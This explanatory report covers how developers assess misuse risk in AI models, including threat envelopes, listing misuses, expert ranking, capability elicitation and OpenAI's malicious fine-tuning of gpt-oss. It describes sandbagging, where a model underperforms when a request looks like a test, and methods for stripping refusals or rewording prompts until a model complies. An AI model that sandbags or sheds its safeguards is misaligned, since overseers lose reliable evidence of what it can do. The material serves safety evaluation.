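*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) predicts that a finished model will probably gain more from enhancements, such as better prompts, tools and scaffolding, as people develop more of them. An assessor therefore needs a safety buffer, a margin between what the model can do today and the level of capability that would be unacceptable.

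Suppose a developer considers a model too dangerous for open release if it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. The model solves 45% today, and better tools add five percentage points every six months. It will reach the limit after 18 months. An assessment that covers six months would pass this model, and one that covers three years would fail it. (The figures are invented, and real progress is less regular.)

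Developers say little about how they choose the margin. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy a score of 25% for its account of later enhancements. The policy mentioned a safety buffer but did not explain which enhancements or forecasts the buffer was based on.

For a hosted model, the period can run until the next planned assessment, provided the developer is willing to restrict the model if the result is bad. The period should be short because forecasts of what attackers' tools will do can become outdated quickly. AISI tracked how quickly models were improving at hacking tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then significantly outperformed the trend.

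An open-weight release has no natural end date. An assessment could cover only the first few years, on the grounds that newer open models will then have made the old one redundant. This is plausible, since AISI estimates that open models are only four to eight months behind closed ones. But if every developer relies on this argument, nobody counts the combined harm that their models make possible. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one.

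### A framework written for open weights

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models. It has four dimensions for judging whether a release is too risky:

- Deployment environment is where and how people run the model, including the rules and oversight that apply there.
- Threat source is whoever or whatever could trigger the harm. For open weights, the framework lists four kinds of people, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to organizations with resources comparable to the developer's own.
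- Enabling capability is what the model can do that makes the harm possible. With open weights, this means the most that a well-resourced actor could extract by retraining the model.
- Societal resilience is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example because its companies fix security flaws quickly.

A release crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what the fourth can absorb. An open-weight model can therefore be too dangerous at a capability level that would be acceptable in a hosted one, because more people can modify it and nobody supervises them.

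In the notation above, the deployment environment and the human threat sources are part of $e$. Enabling capability is a property of the model under those conditions, and societal resilience affects how much harm $H$ results. An assessor working from the seven parameters is most likely to forget resilience, because it describes the victims. It is also the most contested dimension. Open weights can help defenders as well as attackers, and whether they reduce the risk overall depends on how quickly defenders start using them.

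The framework has no scale for any of the four dimensions and no rule for combining them. Tse and colleagues ask for a "holistic judgment" but do not work through an example of a model or a misuse to show how to reach one. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about the same release without being able to identify the source of their disagreement. The lack of a worked example is a bigger problem because Z.AI has a commercial interest in where the threshold falls.

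### An example with three release plans

In a hypothetical example, a company has trained a general-purpose language model that programs well and can operate a computer through typed commands. The company has not stated an intended use. It wants to assess how the model could be misused for intrusion, in which a small criminal group breaks into the network of a medium-sized business and demands a ransom.

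The group has five members and an informal leader. Some can build software around an AI model, but none can retrain one. They know the common hacking methods and rent their servers. They have three months, including preparation, and $100,000, of which they will spend $20,000 on AI computation. Zhang's group of criminals had only a week, but in the hacking records he cites, more than half of intrusions went undetected for longer.

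The company is considering whether to offer the model to the public as a hosted service, offer it only to 200 security firms it has vetted, or publish the weights. The firms would get a version with most refusals turned off, because their work involves attacking clients' systems with permission.

| Parameter | Public hosted access | Vetted users | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of access | Anyone with an account (partly enforceable: the company can close accounts) | 200 firms (enforceable, except against stolen logins) | Anyone (no limit) |
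| Safeguards, worst case | None counted | None counted; the group has a stolen login | None counted |
| Safeguards, more likely case | Refusals, filters, monitoring | Identity checks, filters, monitoring | None counted |
| Modification | No retraining (enforceable) | No retraining (enforceable) | Any, including copies that others have retrained (no limit) |
| Tools | Any the group can get (not enforceable) | Any the group can get (not enforceable) | Any the group can get (not enforceable) |
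| Computing budget | $20,000 (partly enforceable: the group can open several accounts) | $20,000 (enforceable by a cap on each firm) | $20,000 (forecast) |
| Threat actor | The group of five (forecast) | The group of five (forecast) | The group of five (forecast) |
| Period | Six months, then a new assessment (enforceable) | Six months, then a new assessment (enforceable) | Three years (forecast) |

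The two hosted plans have almost the same worst case, since in both the group uses the model without effective safeguards. Vetting mainly reduces the number of criminals who can do this. A company that assessed only the worst case would see little reason to vet anyone, so it needs to assess the more likely case as well.

The company can't enforce any of the assumptions in the open-weights column. The $20,000, the five criminals and the three years may all be sensible forecasts, but a richer group could download the same weights, so the company should also assess the open-weights plan against at least one stronger attacker.

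### How the assumptions go wrong

Suppose the model succeeds at one step of the intrusion in 2% of attempts. If the company's testers allow five attempts at each step, they will report a success rate of about 10% for that step. If the group can make 100 independent attempts, its chance of success is about 87%. Zhang asks whether five attempts or a hundred better reflects an attacker's time and money, and nobody can answer that if the test report doesn't describe the attacker.

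Another mistake is to assume that safeguards will hold, for example by testing the downloadable model only with its refusals intact. Weak testing of open models seems to be common. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four practices the paper recommends for evaluating such models, and most met none.

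An assessment can cover too short a period even when its other assumptions are right. If the company reused the six months from its hosted plan in its open-weights plan, it would miss later misuse, because no one could withdraw the model when the six months ended. Stopping tests too early can have a similar effect. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model it tested succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. Testers who stopped at ten million would have recorded that none of the models could do it.

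An assessor who has learned from these mistakes may overcorrect and allow any attacker, any tools, unlimited money and no end date. The worst case for almost any capable model is then a catastrophe, so the assessment can't help the company choose between its three plans. Even when the assessor specifies a strong attacker, serious misuse is hard to rule out. Zhang reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

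To check the envelope before testing, the assessor can ask which results would lead the company to choose a different plan. If none would, the envelope is too wide. The assessor can then divide it into one envelope for the group of five and another for a state intelligence service, and report the two worst cases separately.

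## Listing and ranking the possible misuses

Once the envelope is written, the assessor needs to list the misuses that are possible within it. A general-purpose model has too many to list in full. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) gives an example that few lists would contain. An AI system that can imitate voices and operate a radio might break into air-traffic control channels and cause crashes. Testers will look only for misuses that somebody has written down, so if this one is missing, they won't check whether a model can do it or whether pilots would be fooled.

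### Four ways to build the list

The assessor can start from harms and work back to the model. One such harm is patients dying because a hospital cannot treat them. The hospital might fail because its computers are down, it has no power, or its staff are following forged instructions. For each cause, the assessor asks how someone could bring it about and where a model might help. This is a good way to find severe misuses, including some that need little technical skill, such as forging instructions. It misses any harm the assessor did not think of, and it tends to miss small harms that become serious when somebody repeats them a million times.

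Working forward from capabilities means listing what a model does well, such as programming or imitating a person's writing style, and asking how someone could abuse each ability. This can find misuses specific to a new model. But the assessor can't start from an ability nobody has noticed, and many of the misuses found this way are minor nuisances. Some of the worst misuses require two abilities together, as in the air-traffic example, so the assessor also has to consider combinations.

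Analysts can also start from the attackers described in the envelope and ask what each of them wants and what is stopping them. This often turns up dull misuses that a study of the model's most impressive abilities would miss. Goldstein and Sastry imagine terrorists who use a language model to plan the timing, location and communications of an attack, although the testers had worried about it designing a new chemical. This approach is limited because analysts tend to assume their adversaries think as they do. In the 1980s, according to Goldstein and Sastry, US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. The threat that emerged came from criminals, who used encryption to hide what they were doing.

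The assessor can also ask a large number of people, or a language model, to suggest uses and abuses. A teacher may know ways of humiliating a pupil that would not occur to a security engineer. Language models are cheap and quick, but they probably tend to suggest misuses that people have often written about. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, review research that uses language models to simulate people. They report that the models reproduce averages and norms well but are worse at reproducing behaviour that depends on a particular group or context, and that their responses are known to be too uniform.

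Barnett and colleagues also used both people and language models, but to compare remedies for harms rather than to find misuses. They studied three harms that generative AI might do through the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. GPT-4 wrote three short stories about each, set in the United States about five years ahead. Members of the public rated the stories and brainstormed remedies. After the researchers merged overly similar suggestions, 31 remedies for political manipulation remained, which allow more than two billion combinations. A computer search then looked for good combinations, using a language model to rewrite the stories as if the remedies were in force and to score the results as the public might.

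The search selected only a few cheap, popular remedies when the researchers gave equal weight to cost, public support and harm reduction, but many varied ones when they gave priority to harm reduction. Selection from a long generated list of misuses would probably depend heavily on the weights too. The study did not measure how many harms or remedies the participants and the model had overlooked, so it provides no evidence that a generated list is complete.

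### Catalogues of known risks

Several organisations publish catalogues that an assessor can use as a check. The largest is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a synthesis of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks, in seven domains and 24 subdomains. Three of the subdomains come under malicious actors and misuse, but others also contain misuses, so an assessor who reads only those three will miss some. Because the repository draws on existing frameworks, it leaves out any risk that none of them lists. A risk may also appear in many frameworks because it is fashionable, not because it is probable.

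*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) compares several catalogues of AI risks. AVID is an open database where people can submit risks. MITRE ATLAS covers attackers' tactics and techniques in cybersecurity and AI security, along with countermeasures. The Generative AI Misuse Taxonomy is closest to what an assessor of misuse needs, because its compilers analysed how people had misused existing systems. For the same reason, it will not contain misuses that only a more capable model makes possible.

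Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue lists sources of risk and ways to manage them. One entry, for example, covers the difficulty of filtering harmful material out of training text collected from the web. An assessor would still have to work out what an attacker could do with a model trained on that text. Gipiškis and colleagues designed the catalogue as a checklist and warn that it isn't exhaustive. Such checklists are best read after the assessor has drafted a first list, because people who read one beforehand tend to reproduce it.

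### How the EU Code identifies risks

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on these risks.

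A developer that signs the Code must always consider four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Loss of control is not misuse, but the other three risks mostly involve it.

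The developer must also look for other risks by listing what the model might do to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its sources include published research, incident databases, interviews with experts and the public, and experience with similar models. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The search starts from harms, but the Code also lists 14 kinds of capability that could be sources of risk, from hacking to the control of physical systems. Considering these two at a time would give an assessor 91 pairs. The Code covers attackers in less detail, including their number, capacity and motivation within one item on a list of other factors.

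Under the Code, a risk is systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. Many real misuses don't meet these conditions. For example, someone who wants help writing threats to a former partner does not need an advanced model. A developer that signs the Code may leave such misuses out of its systemic-risk assessment, but they still belong on a general list of misuses.

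The last step is to write scenarios for each identified risk, showing how it might come about. The Code lets the developer decide how many to write and how detailed to make them. A scenario turns a category such as "cyber offence" into something that people can test. For example, five criminals might use the model to find a flaw in a regional hospital's login system, copy the patient records, lock the originals and demand a ransom. The scenario also affects how hard the testers have to try, because under the Code they should be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario.

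Hugging Face objected in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the Code's first draft, that work on the chosen categories would probably leave too few resources for risks with better recent evidence. This is a reasonable worry about any fixed list, but such a list also prevents a developer from ignoring biological weapons just because testing for them is expensive. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. In principle, the open search for other risks answers Hugging Face's objection. Outsiders will find it hard to tell how seriously developers take that search because, as CSET notes, developers have to publish summaries of their assessments only in limited circumstances.

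### Estimating what the list leaves out

Suppose two teams separately list the misuses of the same model. One team finds 40, the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists, so together they have found 50. A method from ecology called capture-recapture can give a rough idea of how many misuses both teams missed. Ecologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting how many marked fish turn up in a second. The figures here are invented for illustration, and applying the method to lists of AI misuses is not an established practice.

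Let $N$ be the total number of misuses. The first team found a share $40/N$ of them. If the teams worked independently, the first team should have found about the same share of the second team's list, where it found 20 out of 30. Setting the two shares equal gives

$$N = \frac{40 \times 30}{20} = 60.$$

So about ten misuses are on neither list. Even if the teams are independent, chance alone could easily make the estimate wrong by several in either direction.

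The teams are unlikely to be independent, however. Suppose there are 100 misuses, but a security engineer could think of only 60 of them, and the other 40 would occur only to somebody else, such as a social worker or a bank clerk. If both teams consist of security engineers, and each finds its misuses at random among the 60, they can expect the results above, lists of 40 and 30 with 20 in common. The estimate is still 60, but the teams have missed 50 misuses rather than ten. Teams that think alike overlap more than independent teams would, which lowers the estimate. Two teams that have read the same catalogue are therefore a poor choice, and so are two runs of the same language model. It would be better to have one team start from harms and the other from attackers, with members from different professions.

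The estimate can also be too high. If one team concentrates on hacking and the other on fraud, their lists might share only five misuses, which gives an estimate of 240. The estimate also depends on whether entries such as "fake invoices" and "payment fraud" count as the same misuse. If a stricter matching rule cuts the overlap from 20 to 15, the estimate rises from 60 to 80, so the teams should agree on the rule before they compare lists.

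Capture-recapture counts every misuse equally, so the ten missing ones might be trivial or might include the worst of all. An estimate far above the number found is a good reason to keep looking, but one close to that number is only weakly reassuring, because the teams may just have been too similar.

### Gathering evidence on one misuse

Goldstein and Sastry propose a framework, PPOu, for judging how likely people are to use a given AI system for a given misuse. The name stands for plausibility, performance and observed use. In the plausibility stage, testers find out whether the system can do the thing even once, by trying to misuse it as an attacker would or having another AI model try. Plausibility here is narrower than in "worst plausible case", which concerns the whole outcome and not just the model's part in it. In the performance stage, evaluators assess how well, how reliably and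 how cheaply the system does it, and whether it is better than the alternatives. In the observed use stage, they look at whether people actually do it, and if so who they are, what exactly they do and how often.

The stages can be applied to a misuse such as sending American state legislators letters from invented constituents to make an unpopular opinion look popular. A tester can establish plausibility in a few minutes by asking for letters in the voices of a retired nurse, a farmer and a student, which any good chatbot will be able to write.

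For performance, Goldstein and Sastry describe a field experiment by Kreps and Kriner, who sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 state legislators and recorded how often their offices replied and how long the replies were. The offices answered the AI-written letters only a few percent less often. This is good evidence that such letters pass as real, but it does not show that they changed any legislator's mind or vote. Staff might become suspicious if thousands of similar letters reached one office in a week.

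Cost is part of performance too. As an invented example, suppose a writer paid $18 an hour produces six letters an hour, at a cost of $3 each, and a model produces them for one cent each. Ten thousand letters would then cost $30,000 from writers and $100 from the model. A sender can also get supporters to sign a form letter for almost nothing, but staff may recognise it. The model's advantage over a form letter is that it can make each letter different.

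To study observed use, a company that hosts the model can look for accounts that request large numbers of political letters. It can't do this when people run an open-weight model themselves, but legislators' staff could telephone some of the supposed authors. They might discover that a lobbying firm sent the letters, rather than the foreign government people had been worrying about. A lack of reports is weak evidence that there are no fake letters, because the sender wants them to look ordinary.

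After these stages, the main uncertainty about the fake letters is how much they influence legislators. Further tests of the model's writing would not reduce that uncertainty, so the assessor would do better to study how legislators' offices handle their mail.

Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that PPOu covers only misuses that somebody has already listed. They also acknowledge that real assessments are less orderly than the three stages, since an observed misuse may lead testers to start again. Before a model is released, evidence for the last stage has to come from earlier models.

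### Ranking by expert opinion

Most misuses have less evidence than the fake letters, so assessors often ask experts to rank them. Saeri and colleagues did this for AI risks in general with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

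The experts rated the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies would take no new measures against AI risks, and once on the assumption that they would take pragmatic, cost-effective ones. These are the five risks with the highest average severity if there are no new measures:

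| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

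With pragmatic measures, the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell to 12%.

The order of the five means very little, because their average severities differ by at most 0.05 and the confidence intervals overlap. The ranking also depends on what experts are asked. When Saeri and colleagues separately asked every expert to name the three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th by severity.

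Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. The experts knew about AI risks but had no record of accurate forecasting, and domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. People worried about AI may have been more willing to take part, and of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, only 20% completed the survey. Experts rated severity only for risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. The severity scale also had no category for a loss of $50 billion, which was too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

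The categories are the biggest problem for anyone assessing misuse. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a state building autonomous weapons and one person misusing a chatbot, and a model that helps make a biological weapon also belongs under "dangerous capabilities". The experts also rated AI as a whole rather than any one model. The study is a reasonable guide to which broad areas deserve attention, but a developer can't use it to decide whether its own model needs a test for ransom attacks or for poisoned water supplies. The developer could run a smaller Delphi study using its own list and its own envelope, and would do better to sort the misuses into a few broad bands than to rank them from 1 to 50.

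### Choosing what to test

An assessor with 50 misuses and time to test ten should test the most severe ones, however few people are likely to attempt them, and use likelihood to choose among the rest. Multiplying severity and likelihood scores, each from 1 to 5, is a bad method for a worst-case assessment because a catastrophe that almost nobody would attempt scores 5 × 1 = 5, the same as a trivial nuisance that happens every day.

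Evaluators can first remove misuses that are not plausible within the envelope. Some of the others can share tests. For example, attacks on a hospital, a bank and a water company may all depend on finding software flaws, so one set of tests can provide evidence about all three. It also makes sense to spend a small part of the testing time on a few low-ranked misuses chosen at random, because a surprising result would cast doubt on the ranking.

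The table shows how this might work for the company with three release plans, whose model is good at programming and can operate a computer. The ratings are invented.

| Possible misuse | Severity | Expected attempts | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a business for ransom | High | Many | Test |
| Making a toxic chemical weapon | Very high | Few | Test because of the severity |
| Fake letters from constituents | Moderate | Many | Do not test the writing, which is clearly good enough; monitor use |
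| False radio messages to pilots | Very high | Few | Ask air-traffic specialists whether it could work, then decide |
| Causing an earthquake with software | Very high | Unknown | Set aside, as no credible evidence suggests it could work |

The company's model can't speak, but an attacker could connect it to speech software, so this limit is no reason to dismiss the radio messages. The specialists might know of a better reason to dismiss them, such as a check that pilots make before acting on an unusual instruction.

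For every misuse it sets aside, the company should record the reason, the evidence, who made the decision and what would reopen it. Lack of time to test is an acceptable reason if the company records it, since a later reader might otherwise take the missing test as a sign of safety. For the radio messages, the company might write that the specialists thought pilots would notice, and that it will look again if air-traffic procedures change. Developers that sign the EU Code have another reason to keep these records, because they commit to reporting their risk assessments to the EU's AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*.

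A detailed record of untested misuses would also be useful to an attacker. The company can limit the details to a small group and publish only how many misuses it set aside and why. It should revisit the record whenever the envelope changes or someone reports a misuse that was not on the list.

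## Testing the most a model can do

After choosing which misuses to test, the assessor has to run a capability evaluation, a test of how much the model could help an attacker who uses it well. The result depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompts, tools, computation or further training. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the testers made too little effort, and they can't tell which from the score alone.

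### Turning a threat model into tasks

Testers begin with a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a given attacker would use the model to cause a given harm. In the ransom example, the five criminals have to get into the business's network, take over an administrator's account, copy and lock the files, and collect the money. They can probably do some of these steps already, so testing all of them equally would waste effort.

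It makes sense to concentrate testing on the steps that stop most attackers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, which describes practice among the Forum's member AI developers, calls these steps bottlenecks. Experts in the relevant field identify them, and testers write tasks that require the same skills. If the model fails at a step that the attacker needs and can't complete another way, the attacker probably still can't cause the harm.

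This reasoning fails if the experts pick the wrong step. The Forum gives the example of thinking up a new biological threat. A model that is bad at this might still help with another part of the work that nobody tested. Testers also usually examine one model at a time, but an attacker could get ideas from one model and practical details from another.

Testers use safe stand-ins for dangerous steps. For hacking, these include cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, and capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a small system to find hidden text. For biology, testers can ask about harmless laboratory work that requires similar skill. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) had scientists with PhDs write down procedures that they had used themselves and that were not online. The scientists then described what happens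 when somebody gets one step wrong, and the model had to find the mistake.

A stand-in task should be hard in the same way as the real task, not just cover the same subject. A person could pass a multiple-choice quiz on viruses and still be helpless in a laboratory. A test of troubleshooting comes closer to the real difficulty, because experiments often fail for reasons that textbooks leave out.

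### Removing refusals and raising the effort

OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss scored zero on a written test about biological threats because it refused to answer. A model that knew no biology would have scored the same. After Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to stop refusing and trained it further in biology, it scored higher than human experts.

Developers can avoid mistaking refusal for inability by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses. Wallace and colleagues made one through reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0% without harming the model's performance on general science questions. Outside testers who can't retrain a model have to reword their requests until it complies. If they give up early, their results reflect the model's refusals as well as its ability.

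Once the model no longer refuses, testers raise the effort in stages. They might start with a plain prompt, then add tools, allow the model more time and more attempts, and finally train it further on similar tasks. They should continue until the score stops rising or until they have clearly put in more effort than the attacker in the envelope could.

A score that has stopped rising under one technique can still rise under another. When Wallace and colleagues ran several copies of gpt-oss on each biology question and took the most popular answer, adding copies did not raise the score, but web browsing did. Testers who had tried only voting would have concluded that the model was already at its limit.

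Reading the records of failed attempts also helps, since failures can come from a broken tool or a badly worded instruction, which an attacker could easily fix. Testers should keep the tasks they use for tuning separate from the tasks they report results on, or they will overstate how well the model does on new tasks.

### Comparing the model with experts

A model's score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing how people do on the same test. Wallace and colleagues used biology tests that included one on errors in laboratory procedures, where a strong expert scored 54%, and one on virology, where the average expert scored 22%. A model that scored 40% on both would do worse than the strong expert on the first test but score nearly twice as high as the average expert on the second.

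The experts' scores depend on how the testers collected them. The Forum advises considering whether the experts could look things up, how long they had, whether they had a reason to try hard, and whether their expertise matched the test. Experts who are tired, unpaid and offline will score lower, which makes the model look impressive by comparison. "Expert level" also has no fixed definition. Wallace and colleagues used the 80th percentile of expert scores on one test and the experts' most common answer to each question on another.

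According to the Forum, developers may treat a bottleneck as still in place when a novice using the model performs well below an expert. This assumes that only near-expert help is dangerous, which is reasonable for making a biological weapon, where a small mistake can ruin the attempt. It is a poor assumption for fraud or ransom attacks, since mediocre criminals already do a lot of damage.

### Automated tests, agent tasks and red-teaming

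| Kind of test | How it works | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated questions and puzzles | The model answers a fixed set and software marks the answers | Cheap to repeat and to compare between models | Covers isolated skills, and the best models soon solve nearly everything |
| Agent tasks | The model works towards a goal with software tools, sometimes for many hours | Shows whether the model can plan, recover from mistakes and link steps | Expensive to build, and the surroundings are usually simpler than real ones |
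| Expert red-teaming | Specialists play the attacker and adapt to what the model produces | Can find routes that nobody wrote into a test | Slow, hard to repeat, and dependent on which specialists take part |

Developers can also run trials in which people attempt a task with or without the model, but these are slow and expensive.

A model's results can vary widely between kinds of test. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside evaluator Irregular, reports that the OpenAI model solved 20 of 22 isolated hacking tasks at least once, but averaged a 59% success rate on scenarios that required a complete attack. On real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest, which Irregular calls "Elite". Part of the difference comes from the scoring, because solving a task at least once is a more lenient measure than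 an average success rate.

The model also did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. This may be chance, or people's difficulty ratings may not match what is difficult for a model. Testers should therefore be careful about skipping the hard tasks because a model has failed the medium ones.

It makes sense to start with simple tests. If a new model does worse on all of them than an older one that the developer judged safe, more elaborate tests may be unnecessary. The Forum makes an exception for new kinds of ability, such as operating a computer, because the older tests may not cover them.

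### What a run of failures can rule out

Testers often run an expensive task only ten times or so. Let $p$ be the model's true chance of success on one run, and assume that the runs are independent. The chance that all $n$ runs fail is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that is still compatible with $n$ failures at 95% confidence, set this chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

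If a model fails a task in all ten test runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is 26%, so it could still succeed about one time in four.

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker with $k$ independent tries succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. When $p$ is 10%, an attacker with 20 tries has an 88% chance of success. But testers who ran the same model ten times would see no successes about 35% of the time ($0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$). So testers can easily report that a model failed completely when it would probably work for a patient attacker.

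| Runs, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible | Attacker's chance with 20 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 70% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 45% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6% |

To show that an attacker's overall chance of success is below 5%, testers need about 58 failed runs for each attempt the attacker gets. This is feasible for puzzles that cost a few cents each, but rarely for a simulated network that takes a day to run.

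Real tries are not independent, because a model that takes a wrong turn once will often take it again. To allow for this, Wallace and colleagues put the chance of success within $k$ tries at $1-(1-p)^{k^\alpha}$, where $p$ is the chance of success on one try and an $\alpha$ below 1 means that later tries partly repeat earlier ones. As an invented example, if $p$ is 10% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, then 20 tries are equivalent to about 4.5 independent ones, and the attacker's chance of success is 38%, compared with 88% if all 20 were independent. Using a method they call naive, they fitted the formula to gpt-oss's results on professional-level hacking puzzles and estimated that the model would need 367 tries to reach a 75% success rate.

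Averages over several tasks can also mislead. An average success rate of 10% could mean that the model solves each of ten tasks one time in ten, or that it always solves one of them and never solves the others. Extra tries help a lot in the first case and not at all in the second, so testers should report results for each task.

Some of the runs in a typical evaluation are unnecessary. AISI has released optstop, a tool that keeps running tests while results are uncertain and stops when the estimates are precise or stable enough. This leaves more money for tasks that need it, though a stable estimate can still be wrong.

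### Errors that more runs do not remove

Confidence limits on a test result account only for chance. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time with the testers' tools and would succeed 40% of the time with better ones. A thousand runs with the testers' tools will give a very precise estimate of 2%, but they won't reveal the 40% that an attacker with better tools could achieve. Weak elicitation of this kind is the main reason to treat a test result as a lower bound. Attackers can copy whatever the testers did and then try things that the testers didn't think of or didn't have the resources for.

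Unrepresentative tasks can bias a result in either direction. A simulated network without defenders is easier to attack than a well-guarded company, but it may be harder to attack than a company with a server that nobody has updated for years. Leaked answers make a test too easy, so a high score is no longer a useful lower bound on the model's ability. Before letting their model browse the web while solving puzzles, Wallace and colleagues had another model list the websites that contained solutions, then blocked those sites.

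A model may also do worse in tests than in use, which researchers call sandbagging. If training has led a model to give weaker answers when a request looks like a test, repeating the test will only produce another low score. The Forum recommends varying the prompts and comparing results from different kinds of assessment. Testers can also train the model directly on the tasks, because rewarding success may bring out an ability that prompting did not. Even after these checks, testers can't be certain that a low score reflects a lack of ability.

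### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it and tested the result. They called this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker with technical expertise, good equipment for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist training data, and millions of dollars to spend on computing. The attacker could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could give gpt-oss a lot of further training. Such an attacker is far stronger than a small criminal gang, but the assumption is sensible because nobody can take back the weights once they are released.

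The researchers tested the larger of the two gpt-oss models in biology and hacking. OpenAI also tracks whether its models can speed up AI research, but they did not test this because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web as it reasoned. The training data included public and internal sets of biology questions, and laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted errors. For hacking, they gave the model a command line and a web browser, trained it on 264 capture-the-flag puzzles, and kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

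The main baseline was o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both biology and hacking. In biology, the researchers used a version of o3 without refusals, and also compared gpt-oss with human experts and three other open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. In hacking, o3 was the only baseline, so the study can't show whether gpt-oss was better than other open models.

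| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting procedures not found online | Worse | Significantly better than the rivals |

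On the test about errors in laboratory procedures, gpt-oss still did worse than the human experts. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, collaborated on four more tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

The extra training barely helped with hacking. The score on professional-level puzzles rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3 on any test. In five simulated networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 ever succeeded without hints. Removing refusals and adding web search had produced most of the gains in biology, but gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, and it didn't try to search in 74% of them. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon. None of the other techniques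 the researchers tried added more than four percentage points.

"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology but would not substantially advance it. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

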